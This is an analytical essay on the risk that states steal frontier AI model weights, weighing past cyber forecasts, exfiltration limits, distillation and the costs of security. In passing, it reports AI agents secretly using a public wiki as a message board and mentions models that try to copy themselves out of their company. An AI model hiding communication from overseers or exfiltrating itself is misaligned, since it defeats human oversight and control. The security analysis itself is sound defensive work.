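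The forecasts with deadlines also name the weights, or the model itself, as the thing that someone takes. Counting distillation would mean that AI 2027's theft had in effect happened before its authors published the scenario in April 2025, since the agencies date the campaigns to late 2024 at the latest. It would repeat the mistake of the commentators who called the theft of US personnel records a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Distillation is a different event, and it leaves every forecast of weight theft unscored. Nor does it help the sceptics, because the fact that companies copy a model's answers doesn't show that its weights are safe. (Whether distillation makes a state less eager to steal weights is a separate question.)

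### What the silence shows

If no theft has become public, there may have been none, a thief may have gone unnoticed, or a victim may have kept quiet. The more likely it is that a theft would have become public by now, the more reassuring it is that none has.

Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at the news we put the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights at 20%, and that 30% of such thefts would be public by now. Out of 100 imaginary histories, 20 would contain a theft, and the public would know about 6 of those thefts. If no theft is public, we can rule out those 6 histories. That leaves 94, of which 14 contain a theft, so the chance of a theft falls to about 15%.

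If 80% of thefts would be public by now, only 4 of the 20 would still be secret. Silence then leaves 84 histories, and 4 out of 84 is about 5%. In general:

P(theft given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance of a theft before considering the silence, and d is the chance that a theft would be public by now. The formula assumes that nobody would confirm a theft that had not happened.

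| Chance of theft before considering silence (illustrative) | After silence, if 10% would be public | If 30% would be public | If 80% would be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 18% | 15% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 47% | 41% | 17% |

Two people can agree on how to interpret the lack of reported thefts and still disagree about the risk. If they think thefts rarely become public, one who starts at 50% and one who starts at 5% will both stay close to their original estimates. The lack of reports is very informative only if thefts usually become public.

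A theft becomes public only if someone discovers it and someone reveals it. If the chance of discovery is 50% and the chance that a discovered theft becomes public is 60%, then d is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. For d to reach about 80%, both chances would have to be around 90%. That seems too high for discovery, since the OPM, SolarWinds and two Typhoon operations, all state espionage or pre-positioning, stayed hidden for 11 months to more than four years.

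AI companies have a mixed record of disclosing incidents. OpenAI knew about the forum intrusion by April 2023, but the public learned of it only when insiders spoke to a newspaper more than a year later. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used the site as a message board. Later that month, according to Zhang, the company published a new disclosure policy and revealed several previously undisclosed incidents. Disclosure may therefore be more likely now than in 2023, though a company has much more to lose by admitting that it lost its best model than that its agents misused a wiki.

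An older theft is also more likely to have been exposed by now. Investigators, defectors and journalists have had three years to expose a theft from 2023, but only two months to expose one from October 2026. Assume the same 20% starting estimate that a state stole a model. If a theft in 2023 had a 60% chance of being exposed by now, the lack of public reports lowers the estimate to 9%. If a theft in October 2026 had a 10% chance, the estimate falls only to 18%. The lack of reports is therefore most reassuring about old models, which matter least, and is very little evidence about the newest ones.

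The agencies say that by the middle of 2026, Z.AI had used disguised accounts to extract billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Opus 4 for distillation. If Z.AI had already had those models' weights, it could have run the models itself and would hardly have needed the accounts. This suggests that Z.AI did not have the weights, but a Chinese intelligence service could have stolen them without sharing them with the company.

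## Do the reasons for past errors apply to model weights?

Most of the reasons why warnings of cyber catastrophe proved wrong apply only weakly to weight theft. Someone who copies a file doesn't have to time an attack or control its effects, and governments spy far more readily than they sabotage. Sceptics judged the threat by the operations that came to light, and doing so could mislead people again. Motive is the hardest part to judge, because a state can already download models that are nearly as good as those it might steal.

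### Would a state want the weights?

Gartzke criticized predictions of cyber war for inferring intent from capability. That inference is much more reliable for spying than for attacks that cause blackouts, because stolen information is useful in itself and the spying government rarely faces serious consequences. SWP notes that states often design cyber operations to stay below the threshold of war, and that victims may not want to escalate either.

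But a state's best hackers can't steal everything, and they have to choose between model weights and other targets, such as weapon designs and diplomatic cables. States can also distill a model instead of stealing its weights, or use open models, which anyone can download. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, reports that the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than double their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malware.

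A state that wants to build its own models might also prefer to steal know-how. Dean estimates that a leading company's most important research insights from one month fit into about 10 kilobytes of text, and that around 1,000 employees could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. He thinks fairly amateur thieves might obtain some of them, for example by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

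States would have more reason to steal weights if the alternatives got worse. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Theft would also look more attractive if American companies got better at blocking distillation, even though blocking it is a sensible defence.

Dean expects AI companies to guard their weights better once their models speed up AI research, because their lead can then compound. A rival six months behind stays six months behind if both sides progress at the same pace. But if the leader triples its pace by using its own model, as *AI 2027* assumes for early 2027, it makes 36 months of ordinary progress in a year while the rival makes 12, and the gap grows to 30 months. An open model would then be a poor substitute for the best closed one.

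The distillation campaigns are the best public evidence that anyone in China badly wants American models. But companies ran those campaigns, and they chose a method that is cheaper than stealing weights. There is no public evidence that a government has ordered its spies to steal the weights.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains why disruptive operations disappoint the people who plan them. He describes a trade-off between three things:

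- *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- *Intensity* is how badly the operation hurts each target and how many targets it hurts.
- *Control* is the attacker's control over the hacked system and over what happens as a result.

An attacker who improves one of these usually loses some of the others, and can maximise two at most. Hackers have to find a weakness in a system that somebody else designed, get in unnoticed, and keep their access until the attack takes effect. If they hurry, they make more mistakes and have less time to study the system. If they attack more computers, a victim is more likely to notice. Maschmeyer expects progress to slow to "a glacial pace" if they take great care over a powerful attack.

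In two of his examples, attackers lost control of their code. The Morris worm of 1988 was supposed to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so fast that it disrupted much of the network. Stuxnet spread far beyond the Iranian nuclear plant it was meant for, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignored several key factors. A later article in War on the Rocks attributes US Cyber Command's slowness to patient habits inherited from an intelligence agency. If that is right, a better-organised force could work much faster with the same technology. Maschmeyer (2022) answered Healey that cyber operations tend to become less effective as their goals become more important and urgent.

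Maschmeyer studied only operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage something, not those that collect information, but his reasoning suggests that theft is easier. A thief wants the victim's computers to keep working normally, needs only one victim, and can usually wait. His Lawfare summary says hackers must hide their access at least until they have produced their effect, because a victim who finds them can cancel passwords and fix the weakness. A thief only has to stay hidden until the file is copied, since fixing the weakness after that doesn't undo the theft.

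The failures in Ukraine therefore provide little evidence about whether a state could steal weights. Some of the trade-off still applies, though, because a model is most valuable when it is new, so a thief may be in a hurry, and copying a very large file quickly is easier to notice than copying it slowly.

### Large files in few places

Dean assumes that a frontier model's weights take up about 2 terabytes. Copying that much in two months, the period he uses to define security levels, requires a steady 3 megabits per second, which is less than streaming a high-definition film usually takes. The two-hour theft in *AI 2027* would require more than 2 gigabits per second, 720 times as much.

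Whether anyone would notice the slow version depends on how much other data is leaving the data centre. Suppose a company sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, or 4 terabytes of text. The thief would add 33 gigabytes a day, which is less than 1% of that.

But the company can set stricter limits on the machines that hold the weights, because the weights rarely need to leave them. If it limited unexplained traffic out of those machines to 1 gigabyte a day, copying 2 terabytes would take about five and a half years, and by then the model would be worthless. If a thief compressed the file to a quarter of its size, copying it would still take 500 days. Dean thinks the main challenge in reaching level three is restricting fast connections out of data centres.

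Few past victims of espionage had this advantage. The US personnel office could not have relied on a similar limit to protect its records, because even a single stolen file was valuable, whereas half of a model's weights are close to useless.

Large files alone don't prevent theft, though. The hackers who robbed Mercor, the supplier of training data, took 4 terabytes, twice the size of Dean's model, although Mercor probably guarded its data less closely than an AI company guards its weights. An employee inside the data centre might not need the network, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Dean expects the files to grow until early 2027 and then shrink, as developers learn to get the same ability from smaller models.

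### Who gains from the warnings?

Many people who warned of cyber catastrophe stood to gain from being believed. Betz and Stevens cite air forces, which described cyberspace as somewhere to "fly, fight, and win" and argued that they were uniquely suited to take charge of it. Betz and Stevens think the air forces obviously wanted responsibility and resources.

Similar interests surround model weights. When an AI company says that foreign spies want its model, it is also advertising the model. Security researchers gain funding and attention. People who favour a hard line on China gain an argument for limiting chip exports, because if Chinese spies can take the weights, a shortage of chips is one of the few remaining obstacles to using them. (Their opponents can use the same premise, since there is less point in racing ahead if the lead is going to leak.)

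A dispute over software flaws shows how hard it is to find a neutral party. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude to search widely used software for flaws. It warned that attackers could use AI in the same way. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared the company's claims with the public record. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings, but only 126 had been published as flaws, and attackers were known to have used one of those. He concluded that the hype about AI's ability to find flaws exceeded the evidence so far.

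Delay may explain part of the gap, because someone has to confirm a flaw, and usually fix it, before publishing it. Garrity also works for VulnCheck, which sells information about which flaws attackers really use, so a flood of flaws that mostly don't matter is good for its business. In a later article, VulnCheck complained that Anthropic's figures "just don't reconcile", but called tools like Claude incredibly valuable for discovering flaws. Anthropic may therefore have given an exaggerated impression of the numbers and still been right about where the technology was heading.

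If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The antivirus companies that criticised the makers of M.E.Doc had products to sell, and the NotPetya attack proved them right.

Claims that AI companies have weak security are fairly easy to check, because anyone with permission can try to break in. Hacktron's three testers had a business to promote, but that doesn't change the fact that they reached OpenAI's private code. Claims about what a foreign government has secretly done or plans to do leave much more room for exaggeration. The public could not check the story about Chinese logic bombs, for example. The warnings about weak security therefore deserve more trust than the warnings about China's intentions, even when the same people make both.

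### Operations that nobody discovered

The sceptics worked from known operations, which leave out any that were never discovered, and several acknowledged this. The problem is at least as bad for weight theft, because a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. As the calculation on silence showed, the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence about the newest models.

A case from August 2026 shows how long state hackers can keep working. Lee reports that the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools, one for scanning networks and one for hiding where traffic came from. A group of Chinese contractors had run the tools since May 2018. Their employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese armed forces. American investigators may have known about the group for some time, but they did not seize the domains until it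 had run the tools for more than eight years.

In Dean's forecast, the US government learns of China's theft of model weights within a month, much sooner than victims discovered the hackers in the OPM, SolarWinds and Typhoon cases. A shorter delay is reasonable because a large transfer is easier to spot than a few copied emails. One month still looks optimistic, because it assumes that the company is watching the right connection and that the thief doesn't copy slowly.

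Other changes make hackers harder to detect. Lee points out that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Chinese open models do not report on criminals who misuse their models. If a state hacks with an open model on its own computers, no AI company is in a position to notice.

Secrecy is a good reason to think there are more thefts than we know of, but a poor reason to think that most attempts succeed, because failed attempts can go unreported too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies try to steal from AI companies ten times and succeed six times. Two of the six victims find out and admit it, while the companies that blocked the other four attempts say nothing. The public then knows of two thefts instead of six. It also knows of no failures, so someone who calculates a success rate from the public cases gets 100% when the true figure is 60%.

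### Could a thief use what it stole?

Lindsay wrote in HuffPost's *Inflated Cybersecurity Threat Escalates US-China Mistrust* that China struggled to gain a competitive advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legitimately, "let alone make sense of petabytes of stolen data".

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes a similar argument about weapons. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British superiority at sea. A century later, China was struggling to upgrade its fighter jets to rival American ones. Gilli and Gilli explain the difference by arguing that weapons have become exponentially more complex, so imitation no longer saves time or money. After interviewing them for *The Diplomat*, Gady (2019) wrote that, in their view, China could not steal its way to the top.

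This objection is much weaker for weights. The plans for a jet engine don't include the factory or the engineers' experience, but model weights are the finished product. Hacking tools are a closer comparison. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that experts traced to the US National Security Agency. Within three months, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks had both used one of them, and the hackers didn't need to understand how the agency had developed it.

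A thief would still need chips, but getting enough to run one copy would be a small obstacle. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 could hold a 2-terabyte model. Running a thousand copies would take 16,000 chips, which would be a much bigger obstacle. China also has engineers who build and run models not far behind the American ones, so Lindsay's doubts about its ability to absorb foreign technology apply less here than they did in 2015.

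The thief's main difficulty is that open models may soon catch up with the stolen one. Suppose they match a closed model ten months after its release. If a state needs four months to steal the model and one to get it running, it has five months of advantage left. That may be enough for some purposes, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. The state could also use the stolen model to train its own, and the developer couldn't stop it by closing accounts. But weights don't include the methods that produced them, so the state would still have to work out how to build the next model. Gilli and Gilli's argument is more convincing about whether a state can keep up over time than about whether it can benefit from a single theft.

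### Has AI made the old rates useless?

All the past rates come from a time when people did nearly all the work of hacking. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws, over twice the total for 2025, and believed that researchers had found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the 100,222 flaws, a share that VulnCheck calls stable (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

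If attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total. At 1.4%, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

But the share has not been stable for long. Garrity found it fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, so the number of exploited flaws had been growing more slowly than the number recorded. He counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and Cornelißen gives 1,363 for the year up to 13 November. If both figures use the same definition, the monthly number more than doubled after June.

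Other counts show less dramatic growth. Cisco's security researchers found that exploited flaws on the US government's list rose 37% (Hinton 2026). Google's analysts found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026).

| Count | Periods compared | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck (Garrity) | First half of 2026 with the half-year before | Up 45% | Up 10% |
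| US government list (Hinton) | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google (Greig) | January to August 2026 with all of 2025 | Monthly number doubled during 2026 | Up about 67% at an annual rate |

The tracking site Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share of recorded flaws that attackers have exploited, because the recorded total has grown partly through more organisations being allowed to register flaws. Microsoft's monthly updates show that this share can also fall much faster than the risk to customers. Hinton reports that the company listed 975 flaws in September, of which attackers had exploited three, and 1,415 in October, of which they had exploited one.

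These figures are also a poor measure of the danger to weights. A third of the exploited flaws in the half-year Garrity covered were in software for managing websites, mainly add-ons for WordPress. Spies are unlikely to reach a frontier model through such software. Another 28 flaws were in AI products, including tools for building models and managing their workloads, which are closer to the weights.

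The evidence on speed is more relevant. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Google's analysts think hackers may be using AI mainly to work out attacks from published fixes, and less to discover unknown flaws. Hacktron's testers got into OpenAI through a flaw that already had a published fix. A company that installs fixes within days can avoid much of this danger.

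AI also saves hackers labour. In July 2026, according to Lee, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking the Taiwanese government with little human help. They mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. This was much smaller than the OPM theft, but a state that needs fewer people for each operation can attempt more of them. In the earlier example of a company that only just meets Dean's standard, going from 12 to 24 independent attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 46% to 71%, even if the hackers are no more skilful.

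Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers. Garrity checked 1,061 flaws found with AI against VulnCheck's records, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will probably depend on how quickly each company fixes the flaws AI finds.

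A base rate that has predicted well can still fail, as a forecast of the number of security flaws shows. FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicts the yearly total largely from past trends. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* reports that the prediction for 2025 was off by only 7.48%. One of FIRST's forecasters told Computer Weekly that the group expected closer to 60,000 flaws in 2026 but saw a 10% chance of more than 118,000. By mid-November the total was two-thirds above 60,000, and at the autumn's pace it would pass 118,000 in December. The central estimate was far too low, but FIRST had set a wide range, partly because its forecasters had discussed what new technology might do. Past rates of state hacking are still a reasonable starting point, since AI has not changed why states spy or why victims keep quiet, but the range around them should likewise be wider than it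 was in 2024.

### The best reference class

Five sets of past cases could serve as the comparison for weight theft.

| Reference class | How it resembles weight theft | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive operations, such as those in Ukraine | State hackers | Needs timing and control, and visible at once |
| State theft of bulk records, such as the OPM files | Secret, patient, and useful to the thief straight away | Part of the data is valuable, and the victim was poorly defended |
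| State theft of weapon designs | Expensive technology with military value | The thief still has to build the weapon |
| Theft of finished digital tools, such as those the Shadow Brokers published | Works as soon as the thief has it, and the victim was well defended | Small files, and no proof that a state took them |
| Earlier leaks of model weights | The same kind of file | Weaker security, older or smaller models, and no known state |

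The best comparison for the theft of model weights is state espionage against well-defended organisations for data that can be used as soon as it is copied. Disruption is the worst comparison, although nearly all of the scored forecasts are about it. A sceptic who dismisses the warning about weights as another "cyber Pearl Harbor" is therefore judging it by the record of forecasts about disruption, which is the wrong record to use.

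Even the best reference class fits weights poorly in some respects. States can download slightly older weights for free, whereas spies who wanted the OPM files had no substitute and had to steal them. This makes theft of weights less likely than the class suggests. The large size of weight files also makes theft less likely, provided that companies limit how much data can leave their data centres. Theft would be more likely if AI made attempts easier, or if a lead in AI compounded. The class also has no usable base rate, because the known cases are mostly successes and nobody has published a count of failed attempts.

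## How much should the record change belief and action?

The best reference class has no usable base rate, so nobody can calculate the probability of weight theft directly from past cases. People still have to judge how likely theft is, and companies and governments have to decide what to do about it. These are separate questions, because someone who thinks theft is unlikely may still have good reason to pay for protection.

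### What a warning adds to belief

A warning is evidence only if experts give it more often when the harm is coming than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

Likelihood ratio = P(warning if the harm is coming) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of a state theft within five years at 30% before hearing any warning. Suppose also that experts would warn in 90% of cases where a theft was coming and 60% of cases where it wasn't, making a warning 1.5 times as likely when a theft is coming. Out of 100 cases, 30 would involve a theft, and experts would warn in 27 of those. They would also warn in 42 of the 70 cases without a theft. Since 27 of the 69 warnings would precede a theft, hearing a warning raises the chance from 30% to about 39%.

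If experts warned in all 100 futures, the warning would rule out none of them and the chance would stay at 30%. So when someone would have given a warning in any circumstances, only the evidence behind it can justify changing our beliefs.

| Chance before the warning | Experts warn if theft is coming | Experts warn if it is not | Chance after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 39% |
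| 30% | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 69% |

How persuasive a warning is depends most on the rate of false warnings. Experts who already warn before 90% of thefts have little room to improve, and even a perfect hit rate would raise the probability of theft after a warning to only 42%. Cutting false warnings from 60% to 10% would raise it to 79%. The starting estimate also matters a lot, since two people who begin at 10% and 60% will still be far apart after hearing the same warning.

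When experts warn this readily, their silence is more informative than their warnings. With the original figures, they would not warn in 3 of the 30 futures with a theft and 28 of the 70 without one, so silence would lower the estimated chance of a theft from 30% to about 10%.

Repeated warnings add up only if they are independent. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 30% probability to 49%, but many warnings about model weights have a common source. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, uses that report's security levels to argue for a national programme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes both the levels and the description of the attacker from RAND. Together, the three documents count as closer to one warning than to three.

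The scored forecasts aren't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for cyber warnings. Seven of the eight alarmist forecasts with a clear result were false alarms, but the ratio requires the share of uneventful periods in which someone warned, and nobody has counted the periods without warnings. A full count would make the calculation possible, as in the Australian guide's invented example, where forecasters predicted rain on 78% of wet days and 15% of dry days, giving a ratio of about 5.

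### Which kind of warning deserves most credence?

Claims that a company is vulnerable deserve the most weight, because testers can check them. A break-in like Hacktron's would almost never succeed against a secure company, so it is strong evidence of weakness in the systems the testers reached. But a theft requires more than weakness. In the earlier invented example of a strategically decisive model, the chance of a theft was 34%, assuming an attempt had a 60% chance of success. If a security review raised that estimate to 80%, the chance of a theft would rise to 45%.

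Companies could provide more evidence of this kind. In April, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights against Chinese attackers (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). A "no" would be strong evidence because it could hurt the company that gave it, but a "yes" would be much weaker evidence because a company would be tempted to say it whether or not it believed it.

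It is fairly safe to believe that powerful states would try to steal a strategically decisive model, given how widely they already spy. We can be less confident that they would succeed, because failed attempts rarely become public.

Testimony about the threat adds little to either belief. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state espionage, saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Both statements may well be true, but people in these jobs would probably make them whether or not a theft of weights was near. An indictment describing a specific attempt to reach a model's weights would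 be much more informative.

Dated forecasts deserve the least confidence, because both the theft and its timing have to be right. If the chance of a theft over five years is 40%, spread evenly, the chance in any one quarter is only 2%. Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still doubt *AI 2027*'s prediction of a theft in early 2027. Dated forecasts are still worth making, because they are the only kind that can be proved wrong once a set date passes.

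### When is protection worth its cost?

The simplest rule for action is the cost-loss rule, which comes from weather forecasting. If protection costs C and would avert a loss of L, it is worth buying when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the harm without protection. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion if a state stole its weights, and could prevent the theft for $1 billion. The threshold is then 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% should pay, and so should someone who puts it at 15%, so the two have no practical reason to settle their disagreement.

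The rule assumes that protection always works. If protection stops only a share s of thefts, the threshold rises to C / (s × L). For a measure that stops half of thefts, the company's threshold doubles to 20%.

It also assumes that whoever pays for the protection would suffer the loss. Nevo argues that AI companies would bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign power planted hidden weaknesses in a company's models for use in a war, for instance, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security alone may also fall behind its rivals. The thresholds for a company and its country can therefore be very different, as these invented figures show:

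| Protection | Cost | Thefts stopped | Threshold for a company that would lose $10 billion | Threshold for a country that would lose $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $50 million | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Strong | $1 billion | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| Maximum | $20 billion | 90% | Never worth it | 44% |

A warning that raises the probability from 30% to 39% changes none of the decisions in this table. Basic and strong protection are worth buying at either probability, but maximum protection is not.

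Nobody knows how large the loss from a theft would be, and its size can matter more than the probability of theft. If a theft would cost the country $500 billion, the probability needed to justify maximum protection falls from 44% to 4.4%. The loss might be that large for a model that could automate AI research, but it would be small for a model that open models were about to match.

The table also compares each measure with doing nothing. A country that already had strong protection would pay another $19 billion to stop a further 40% of thefts. With $50 billion at stake, the extra spending is worth it only if the probability is above 95%.

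The calculation also leaves out some benefits. Defences against spies also stop criminals, and Thiergart and colleagues say these defences overlap substantially with those against an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Counting these benefits would lower every threshold.

### The costs of heeding warnings too much

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows how much level-five security would interfere with research. Developers would keep their most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, and the weights in even more isolated areas that run only tested and approved code. To move more data out of those areas than a strict limit allows, staff would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Two people with the highest clearance would always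 have to be present wherever there were protected systems. Nevo estimates that such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars at full scale.

Secrecy is another drawback, because it can make it harder for outsiders to check whether a company is secure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI had tightened access to sensitive information and vetted staff more closely. The company reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. But restricting what employees can see does little to stop outsiders from distilling a public model.

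Suspicion can harm people who have done nothing wrong. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Investigators openly examined about 150 academics, and prosecutors charged about two dozen. One was Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

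Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. These figures probably overstate the initiative's effect. The respondents were not a random sample, and many also feared anti-Asian violence, which had grown during the pandemic. The number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China was already rising every year before 2018, though it rose faster afterwards in most fields.

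AI companies depend heavily on foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also describes how a broad rule can abruptly shut them out. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the rule on 30 June.

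The two senators also asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed and how many of them had access to the weights. Their concern has some basis in a report they cite, which says that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and that Beijing pressures those who work on frontier AI abroad. But nationality is a poor way to identify spies. Suppose 1,000 employees have access to the weights, 200 of them are Chinese nationals, and five are passing secrets to China. Even if four of the five were Chinese nationals, barring all 200 would remove 196 innocent people and leave one spy in place.

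Just Security recommends matching the checks to each person's access instead. Most employees would need only basic screening, while the few who could move raw weights would face the strictest checks. This would cost much less than excluding foreigners and would also cover the fifth spy in the example.

### Is security against superpowers realistic?

The strongest published case against trying to stop the most capable states is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then at the data company Scale AI. They call security against superpowers "implausible" because closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort and would severely hold back the country that tried.

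Much of their argument is about staffing. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding all these people would push talent abroad, and a company would then have to move everyone else to an isolated site.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather defend against terrorists and insiders who want to release a model for ideological reasons than against rival states. If someone published the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, anyone could use the model, whereas a rival state would probably keep a stolen copy to itself. Hendrycks's companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2025), sets the goal at security level three or four. Level four is meant to withstand an intelligence agency's standard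 operations, so even this argument for restraint may require better security than OpenAI and Anthropic had in December 2026.

The authors can accept some risk of state theft partly because they expect deterrence to restrain superpowers. In their view, a state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and trying to make the project spy-proof could provoke them. One reader of Hendrycks's post objected that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks. The war in Ukraine supports that objection, but the authors also consider sabotage by insiders and missile strikes on data centres.

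The argument also distinguishes too sharply between thieves, since a state that stole a model might guard it badly and lose it to criminals or leakers. The NSA apparently lost the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published, even though it had strong reasons to protect them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue persuasively that maximum security would be very expensive today, but there is still reason to prepare for it. Nevo proposes developing the tools and building small test facilities now, without necessarily using them everywhere. Companies could then raise their security quickly if a model became important enough. Nevo says having this option would not in itself slow AI progress, though it would still take money and scarce engineers.

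### The costs of waiting

A company can relax rules that turn out to be too strict, but it cannot take back stolen weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) concludes that governments should therefore prepare for weight theft mainly by working to prevent it. It also argues for preparing for threats that are plausible but not certain.

A warning's plausibility is not enough to justify acting on it, since a cyber Pearl Harbor has been plausible for thirty years and has not happened. A government still has to compare the costs of acting with the likely losses from theft. Overreaction can also do lasting damage if it drives scientists out of the country, because they may not return. But a stolen model could remain dangerous for as long as it is useful.

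Strong security also takes years to build. In 2024 RAND wrote that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate protection would require investments "starting today". Thiergart and colleagues explain that some of the work cannot wait because chip makers have to include security features before they finish a design, and secure buildings take a long time to construct. The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level five within six months of deciding to do so.

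The cost-loss rule has to change when protection takes this long to put in place. The organiser of an outdoor event can wait for Friday's forecast before cancelling, though cancelling on Thursday would have been cheaper. But a company that waits until spies are clearly after its weights cannot get level-five security in time, however much it spends.

Preparing early can therefore make sense at a lower probability than buying full protection. Suppose the company in the table could spend $200 million now to have strong protection ready. If a theft later became certain without that protection, the company would pay the $1 billion to buy it and avoid half of the $10 billion loss on average, a net gain of $4 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of reaching that point is above 5%, compared with the 20% threshold for buying the protection now.

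If *AI 2027* is right that a state will steal model weights in early 2027, level-five security will come at least a year too late, and companies will have to rely on quicker measures, such as letting fewer people reach the weights and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them.
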